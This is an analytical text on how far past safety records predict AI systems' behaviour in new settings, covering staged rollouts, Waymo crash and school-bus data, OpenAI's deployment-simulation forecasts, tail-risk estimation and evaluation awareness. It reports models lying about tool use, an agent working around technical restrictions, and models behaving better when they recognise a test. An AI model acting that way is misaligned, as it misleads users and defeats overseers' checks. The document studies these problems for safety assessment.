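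A simple plan for test cars begins with one vehicle. The assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is no more than 1 per 100 million kilometres, which is close enough to zero for a short trial, and wants 90% confidence at each stage. Each new stage can therefore include up to three times as much driving as the record so far. After one month without an accident, the developer can run 3 cars for a month, and then 9 cars for another month. If there are still no accidents, the fleet has accumulated 13 vehicle-months, and the developer can run another 39, or about 4.3 months for the 9 cars.

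A safety record justifies a much shorter period of further use if the fleet is growing. Suppose a record without accidents justifies driving up to five times the recorded distance in the next stage. With a fixed number of cars, one year without an accident justifies the next five. If the developer adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time, and one year justifies only about 1.45 more. If the developer then doubles the rate of production after five years without an accident, the justified period falls from about 7.2 years to 5.8. A developer who adds users quickly can therefore reach the limit of justified use in weeks, even if it had seemed years away.

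Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes between stages. The developer of a hospital assistant would meet that condition more easily by adding more of the same work on one ward than by adding new hospitals. Each new hospital or ward is an untested setting, so the developer would need a no-worse-than claim for every expansion. Bishop and colleagues say they still need to study how to combine such claims with their method. They also note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive, so the earliest records are the least representative.

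The method also fails after a single accident, which shows that the rate isn't zero and removes all the confidence that depended on $P$. The developer's claim about the hospital allows some failures, so this kind of staged rollout is poorly suited to ordinary errors in patient records. It would suit a rarer outcome, such as a fatal medication error, if someone could justify a high probability that the assistant will never cause one. A language model alone probably couldn't justify that probability, but adding a simple check that blocks dangerous doses might.

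For ordinary errors, the developer can start with a small number of tasks and return to the calculation for one setting. If it starts out 80% confident that the error rate is at most 1 per 10,000, it needs about 1,730 tasks without an error at the new hospital, which takes roughly nine days at 200 tasks a day. This approach suits a developer with no record there, because it needs only enough initial confidence to justify the first few days and doesn't have to show that the hospital resembles any other.

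The first patients bear most of the remaining risk. Before there is any record, the method of Bishop and colleagues guarantees only a probability $P$ that a stage will pass without an accident. With $P$ at 82%, the first stage could have up to an 18% chance of an accident, while an equally large second stage would have at most 5%. A small first stage limits how many people the system can harm, but the worst-case probability of an accident is the same for one task as for a thousand. If the true rate of the hospital's ordinary harmful errors were 20 per 10,000 tasks, the first 1,730 tasks would produce about three or four.

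Clinicians could check every entry before it reaches a patient's record. They would have to count each mistake they caught as a failure, or the trial would measure the assistant and its checkers together. Their checking might also get worse as the assistant improved, just as Zhao and colleagues warn that safety drivers are likely to become less alert and less ready to intervene as a self-driving car gets better. When the clinicians stopped checking, the setting would change again, and the developer would need a reason to believe that the assistant would do no worse unsupervised than it had in the trial.

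## Self-driving cars that move to a new city

Driverless taxi companies face a real version of the hospital developer's problem. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Each time it expands, it deploys a system that has a long driving record elsewhere but none in the new city. Waymo must report its crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders can check how well the record from some cities predicts safety in others.

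### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as US drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%. By the formula for clean records, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before release, because existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to cover the required distances.

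By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the total would have passed 275 million in July.

Waymo's mileage alone doesn't settle the comparison, because those miles must also be free of deaths. Waymo's figures combine deaths and serious injuries, and its published rates imply three crashes of either kind. If none was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's target. If one was fatal, the bound is 1.75, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles to meet the target.

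The calculation also assumes that the cars and their driving stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini describing the argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Since 2023, Waymo has changed its software and added Austin and Atlanta to its record.

### Which human drivers to compare

Less severe crashes happen often enough to estimate their rates more precisely. The table shows Waymo's rates for crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault, alongside its estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The intervals come from applying Waymo's method, an exact Poisson calculation, to the crash counts implied by its rates.

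| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

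Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo produces these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports that the regulator publishes, and it releases the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the most recent paper Waymo lists, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The gap between Waymo's crash count and the benchmark varies widely by type. In the record to June 2026, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 predicted.

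The benchmark depends on which human drivers it includes. The national average is not directly comparable with Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, which is only slightly lower than the 0.77 or so injuries per million miles that Americans reported in 2013. The national figure counts injured people, includes freeways and omits unreported crashes, while Waymo's counts crashes on surface streets and includes every alleged injury.

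Even two national averages can differ. Waymo gives a US rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. If it used the first, a fleet that drove exactly like the average American would look about 1.7 times as dangerous.

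Comparing the taxis with drivers from the same city changes the result again. If Waymo instead used the five-city average of 3.77 in every city, its reduction for the same driving would rise from 71% to 85% in Phoenix and fall from 90% to 82% in San Francisco.

Some streets in a city are also more dangerous than others, and the taxis may use them more than other drivers do. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting human crash rates in each area by the miles its taxis drive there, the same reweighting the hospital developer used for medication orders.

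It is hard to tell from the published averages how much the street-level adjustment changes the human benchmark. In an earlier comparison covering 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported a human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. The current benchmarks for those cities, which include the adjustment, average about 3.72. Waymo's mix of miles among the three cities has also changed, so the adjustment may explain only part of the rise.

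Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hours its taxis work because the data on human driving are annual averages. It does raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

A city might also want to know whether the taxis are safer than sober, attentive drivers. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, who are hard to exclude because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

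### Which cities' miles count for the next one

Waymo's injury rates vary surprisingly little across the five cities. If the true rate were the same in all of them, differences at least as large as those in the table would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The human benchmarks differ by a factor of more than three.

This affects which figure a developer should use to predict crashes in a new city. One option is the crash rate per mile, and another is the percentage by which the taxis' crash rate is lower than human drivers'. We can compare the two by predicting San Francisco's injury crashes from the other four cities. The rate per mile predicts 56 and the percentage reduction predicts 150, while Waymo had 55. For Los Angeles, the predictions are 41 and 24, and Waymo had 58.

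Neither method works well for Los Angeles, but the rate per mile is closer in four of the five cities, and both methods are close in the fifth, Austin. A claim that the taxis will have fewer than, say, 1.5 injury crashes per million miles in a sixth city therefore has more support than a claim that they will cut injuries by 82%. Errors in the human benchmark also affect only the second claim.

Even the first claim rests on five cities. If a sixth city is exchangeable with these, there is a 1 in 6 chance, before anyone sees the records, that it will be worse than all five. A city with snow may not be exchangeable with them. Waymo says none of its current cities gets appreciable snowfall, so another hundred million miles in Phoenix would do little to support a claim about driving in Minneapolis.

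For serious crashes, the local record is often too short to use alone. Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of having none. The 95% upper bound from Atlanta alone is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Pooling all five cities gives a bound of about 0.03. An assessor who wants to claim that the taxis have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in Atlanta therefore has to rely mainly on data from the other cities.

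### The school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month after a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July. Based on this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before.

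Reports of more incidents soon followed. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter from the Austin school district that documented 19 illegal passes. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports later totals of 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, rather than to taxis meeting unfamiliar buses in new markets. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The taxis already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a taxi waiting behind a stopped bus as blocking the bus, and make the taxi drive on.

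On this account, the problem could have occurred in any city with school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, selected by their software regardless of where they drove. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December.

The account may be incomplete. Atlanta's count of nine begins in May 2025, before the faulty release, although Blad doesn't give the date of each incident. Violations also continued after the fix. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, but that period included the summer holidays,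 when its taxis would have met few school buses.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus. A second federal agency, the NTSB, is investigating this case and others in Austin.

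Austin may also have found more violations because cameras on its buses recorded them. The district then reported them to the police. A district without cameras would probably record fewer violations, even if the taxis behaved the same way.

### Would another class have given warning?

The crash record couldn't have shown that the taxis were illegally passing stopped school buses, because it leaves out violations that don't cause a crash. The taxis could have passed every stopped school bus and still driven a billion miles with few injuries, as long as no child was in the way.

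A better reference class would count encounters with stopped school buses, including those without a collision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requests this number from Waymo for each vehicle, and also requests information on whether the system treats school buses differently by location. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the failure rate was higher in Austin or whether the taxis encountered more buses there.

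Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the taxis handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. The 12 citations would be about 9 failures per 10,000 encounters if the taxis had 2,000 encounters a week in the autumn of 2025, and between 3 and 4 if they had 5,000. Both rates are probably too low, since police don't cite every illegal pass.

If Waymo's explanation is right, the software didn't yet have the fault before the August release, so even a perfect record of encounters from that period might have given false reassurance. The useful reference class was encounters with the new release in any city. About 3,000 of these without a failure would have supported a claim of fewer than 1 failure per 1,000. If the true rate were 9 per 10,000, there would have been about a 93% chance of seeing at least one failure in 3,000 encounters.

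A developer could have chosen this class in advance. The law sets special rules for stopped school buses, and the release changed how the taxis predicted other road users' behaviour, so there was reason to test these encounters again. But testing on public roads would have exposed children to the risk of those 3,000 encounters. Simulation or a closed track would have been a better place to start, though neither fully reproduces the street.

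The school districts asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children travelled to and from school. This would have cut encounters, and therefore illegal passes, to almost zero whatever was causing them, so the proposal didn't depend on estimating a failure rate.

Flooding raises a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a taxi on a faster road may slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. A driving record from dry streets would provide little evidence about this fault, and total mileage doesn't show how many miles were wet.

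Waymo judges whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, through a safety case and an internal approval process, and later checks that judgement against the crash record. It says this cycle builds confidence that the process will give similar results as it expands into new areas. The reference class for that argument is past releases rather than past miles. The August 2025 release is a failure in that class, though a table of injury rates would not show it as one.

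### When the record omits the kind of failure

A record can also mislead an assessor if it lists a failure without its type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. The paper examines what happens if the log shows only that the monitor failed.

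The analysis uses conservative Bayesian inference, as in the earlier calculation for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In the example, the assessor is initially 90% sure that the monitor fails on at most about 1 decision in 10 billion. She wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is within a somewhat higher limit. As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log would have recorded the type of failure.

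Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some limit, and then fails once. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the monitor needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore her confidence. If the log does record the type, it needs about 10 trillion more, provided she can defend a minimum probability for each type. If she can defend a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough.

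The more detailed log leaves her less confident because the type of mistake is further evidence about whether the taxi is safe. Suppose a safe taxi makes 1 mistake per 10,000 bus encounters, nearly always a needless wait, and illegally passes a bus only once in 10 million encounters. An unsafe taxi makes 20 mistakes per 10,000 encounters, half of them illegal passes. A mistake of any kind is then 20 times as likely with the unsafe taxi, but an illegal pass is 10,000 times as likely.

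Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who treats all failures alike can be far too optimistic, even though she may think it cautious to make no assumption about which kind occurred. They recommend calculating her confidence for every combination of failure types that the log allows, and reporting the lowest. The "no number is enough" result comes from an extreme prior in which a good monitor never makes one kind of mistake, so an assessor with evidence against that prior can avoid the result.

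Their analysis covers missing labels but leaves wrong labels and uncertain counts to other work. Their results apply only to periods between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. A log of the school bus incidents should therefore record the software version, whether a remote assistant intervened and what the assistant said. A developer who grouped the January incident with those from September might credit the software fix with preventing a mistake that a person made, or blame the fix for not preventing it.

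### Miles, crash reports and a human baseline

Driverless taxis are still one of the easiest AI systems to assess from past records. Every company can measure its exposure in miles, so records from five cities can go in one table. Federal rules require companies to report any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so the failures that matter most are hard to leave out. Police records and traffic surveys also show how often human drivers crash on similar roads.

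Few other AI deployments have any of these. The developer of the hospital assistant counts tasks, but one hospital may log a patient's discharge as one task and another as twelve. A wrong entry in a record can go unnoticed for months, and there may be no regulator requiring anyone to report it. The hospital may not know how often its own clerks make the same mistake, so even with an accurate failure rate for the assistant, it couldn't tell whether patients would be safer.

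## Whether a language model's record predicts its next deployment

For ChatGPT, OpenAI has much of what the hospital developer lacks. It has records of real conversations and can check all of them against one definition of failure. It also releases a new model every few months, so it can repeatedly test whether one model's record predicts how often the next will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares two forecasts for three of OpenAI's releases. The first assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. The second comes from running the new model on the last model's conversations and counting the failures.

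### Replaying old conversations

The researchers call the second method deployment simulation. They take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, cut each conversation off after that message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, itself a language model, checks each reply for a particular kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that contain it is the forecast. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same grader on a sample of the new model's real replies.

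The simulation uses old conversations, so it keeps the old operating profile, the shares $p_i$, but it measures the new model's own failure rates $f_i$. (Reweighting updates the shares and keeps the old failure rates.) The simpler forecast, which the study calls the previous-rate baseline, keeps both the old shares and the old failure rates. It is plain reference-class reasoning, with the last deployment as the reference class.

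The study tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background. In one of them, "calculator hacking", the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

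Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at GPT-5.4's real rates the next day. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

### Simulation against the last model's rates

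The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation was closer in the first four, and the previous rate was closer in the last three.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
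| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the methods, the researchers scored each forecast $p$ against the $K$ cases they found in $N$ real replies:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

Lower scores are better, and the true rate scores lowest on average. The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If neither method had a real advantage, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The data don't support the study's prediction that the simulation would score better. They also don't show that the previous rate is better, since 20 categories from one release are a small sample.

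The average also depends heavily on the most common misbehaviours. The simulation underestimated fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 and calculator hacking by a factor of 21, yet the first error worsens the score more. Underestimating extremism by a factor of 3.5 worsens it only about a fortieth as much as the error on fabricated facts. A reviewer who cares most about rare and serious failures would want a different score.

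The two methods were about equally accurate for GPT-5.4 when judged by the ratio between forecast and outcome, with a median error of roughly a factor of 1.5 for both. The previous rate's worst error was about fivefold, for extremism, well below the simulation's 21-fold miss. But the previous rate's error was larger when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 and the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold.

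Safety claims depend on upper limits, so an underestimate matters more than an overestimate. If OpenAI had claimed that each kind of misbehaviour would be at most twice as common as forecast, the claim would have been false for 5 of the 20 categories with either forecasting method. Sampling error explains little of this. If the calculator-hacking forecast came from about 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, its 95% upper bound was about 4 per 100,000. The real rate was nine times that. The bound was valid for replayed conversations, but the real deployment did not belong to the same reference class.

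OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less. OpenAI says it emphasises large changes because developers most need to foresee them.

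That is reasonable, but the comparison favours the simulation. When the previous rate serves as the forecast, its error is the amount by which the rate changed, so sorting categories by change also sorts them by the size of that error. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, though a developer could try to predict this with the simulation. In the published figures, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was more accurate than the previous rate in four of them.

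A developer can combine the two forecasts, much as partial pooling combines a hospital's own record with those of other hospitals. The geometric mean of the forecasts would have scored slightly better on average than either one alone, although it is easy to pick that rule after seeing the results.

The simulation predicted changes better than OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult conversations predicted 7. For extremism, the difficult conversations produced no failures with any of the models, though the real rate rose and fell severalfold. Such conversations may still be useful for finding failures, but they are a poor reference class for predicting how common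 failures will be.

### When the last deployment is a good class

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This should have reproduced its real rates, but for some categories the results were far off. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since changed it. They then used GPT-5.4 to replay both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own, and the rates from the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

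The last deployment was a fairly good guide to what users would say, but a less reliable one to how the next model would answer. The study lists how the real rate of nine kinds of disallowed content changed at each of the three releases. Of those 27 changes, 13 were by a factor of at least 1.5, so a prediction that a new model's rate will stay within a factor of 1.5 of the old one would be wrong about half the time. The previous rate is most useful when the developer has a specific reason to think that the new model handles a kind of situation the way the old one did.

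"The last deployment" isn't a single reference class either. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused the weekly variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, which is a broad class, but later concluded that a narrower class of only the most recent conversations might have been better.

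They tested a more distant class with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these through each new model gave forecasts off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. This is surprisingly good for two-year-old conversations, and outside auditors can use them without access to OpenAI's logs. But WildChat, like the recent conversations, consists of people chatting with OpenAI's models, so the test gives little evidence about a move from chat to, say, hospital administration.

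The main study tests a new model in a familiar setting, while the hospital developer has a familiar model in a new setting. The study also leaves out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. A hospital's use of the model would probably fall into at least one of those groups.

The record also covers only three releases. If releases are exchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 4 chance of producing a larger error than any of these three, however many conversations each contains. The same grader judged the simulated and real replies, so any kind of failure it always misses would be left out of both sets of results, and the forecast would look accurate.

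The hospital developer could still use the method if the new hospital has years of written requests from doctors to its clerks. The developer could run the assistant on a sample of these requests, using a copy of the records so that no mistake reaches a patient. This would measure the assistant's failures on the hospital's own work before its first real task. The developer still wouldn't know whether doctors would write to the assistant the way they write to clerks.

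### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

A replay can only reveal failures common enough to occur in it. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of showing it. A deployment of a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about 3 per 100,000 replies, then searched some 700,000 real conversations and found none. If a single case were enough to identify a new kind, this result would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.4 per 100,000. But they assumed that their search would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds at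 once, which raises the bound to 2.9 per 100,000. The evidence that the search works is thin. It comes from one earlier and fairly common misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which the search would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred in testing. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it produced one. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The riskiest queries account for much of the danger, and their elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

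Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The researchers estimate both from the ten riskiest queries in a test and extrapolate. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The value of $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a third, so the formula takes off another third for each further factor of ten. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had seen no harmful answers would learn that a larger deployment probably will produce some.

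They tested this on queries, written by another model, that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim, and about a third of the forecasts for the riskiest query were too low. Even so, ordinary counting would have given only an upper bound.

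Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which holds in their experiments because they drew both sets from one pool of generated queries. They did not study changes in the distribution, and they point out that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it. So the method can use a model's record to predict its behavior in a larger deployment of the same kind, but not in a different setting.

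Measuring small elicitation probabilities by ordinary sampling takes many samples. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* needs fewer because it draws them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for this with importance weighting. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

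Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, criticise direct sampling, including OpenAI's simulation, for losing precision as failures become rarer. They instead search in rounds. If each round keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and looks for more like them, the prompts left after three rounds represent the worst 1 in 1,000. They tested 12 models for extremely long or repetitive answers. However, their prompts were strings of text generated from random numbers, and the estimated probabilities changed a great deal when they generated the prompts differently. They say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

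### New abilities and new tools

Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", where affordances are the things a model can do. If the new model can order drugs and the old one couldn't, no old conversation will contain a drug order, so replaying more of them or searching them for rare failures doesn't help.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change. OpenAI had given a few staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model did things that the tests for earlier models had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In some cases, each step looked acceptable by itself, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was doing something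 its users would not have approved. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access.

The earlier models' record was accurate, but it covered only models that stopped at obstacles. It could not have shown what a more persistent model would do, just as the old plants' records could not have shown the fault in Ladkin's temperature sensors. A longer record of the same kind would have made the restrictions look even safer.

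Longer runs also raise the failure rate per run, even if the risk per action stays the same. If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm, a session of 20 actions goes wrong about once in 5,000 times, and a run of 5,000 actions about once in 20. A developer who applied the short sessions' failure rate to the long runs would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 250.

After adding the safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against known problems, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI chose situations where the model had already misbehaved.

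Replaying the work of AI agents is also difficult in practice. Their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harms the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this by showing a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated ending to the same coding session. When the simulating model had little information about the original session, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 12% of the time. When it could also consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI had these materials because the sessions all came from its own staff, but a developer deploying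 a model in a new hospital would have far less information.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues goals its developer doesn't want. A record from tests the model can recognise could therefore be almost irrelevant to how it behaves in deployment, even if the record is long and accurate.

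Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different records are by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also counted how often the model's written reasoning during the work referred to how others might be overseeing or grading the model.

| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Model reasoned about oversight |
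|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Alignment tests | about 100% | 62–76% |
| Capability tests | 99–100% | 0.8–29% |

The ordinary tests were recognizable as tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misidentified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

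GPT-5.2 seldom took either simulated or real conversations for tests. OpenAI infers that models don't seem able to tell the two apart, but that claim is slightly stronger than the figures support, and a future model could still notice some small difference. The comparison of real and simulated coding sessions is more direct evidence because the judge had to pick out the simulated one, though a better judge might succeed.

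If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, test tasks and real tasks are not exchangeable, because the model is less likely to fail a task it recognises as a test. Reweighting by kind of task won't correct for this, because the difference can remain even when the tasks are equally difficult and occur in the same proportions in both settings.

If a model can recognise tests, a frequentist can bound its failure rate in real use only by counting the tests that it took for real work. Suppose a model passes 3,000 ordinary tests and recognises 99.5% of them as tests. Only the other 15 are relevant to real use, and they give a 95% upper bound of about 18% on its failure rate there. If it passes 3,000 simulated tasks and takes 5% of them for tests, 2,850 are relevant and the bound is about 0.1%. These figures assume that the model recognises tests as reliably while working as it does when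 asked afterwards. If it recognises fewer while working, as may well be the case, more of the ordinary tests count.

Suppose a Bayesian thinks there is a 10% chance that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. She believes that such a model would fail on 1% of the tasks it takes for real work, and that the model otherwise never fails. After the model passes the 3,000 ordinary tests, her estimate falls only to 8.7%, because a model that behaves well when tested would be expected to pass nearly all of them. After it passes the 3,000 simulated tasks, her estimate falls almost to zero. The simulation gives her much stronger evidence, but only if she is right that the model didn't recognise it as a test.

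Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a general version of this problem. Imagine two models that behave identically except on inputs with some special feature, where one is safe and the other isn't. The feature appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of inputs in use. An evaluator who runs $m$ random tests has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of never meeting the feature, and in that case nothing in the results can tell her which model she has. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, her estimate of the failure rate in use must be wrong by an average of at least

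$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $L$ is the difference between the models' failure rates on inputs with the feature. If the feature appears in 1 test in 10,000 but in half of real use, and the unsafe model always fails on it, then after 1,000 tests the average error is still at least 11 percentage points.

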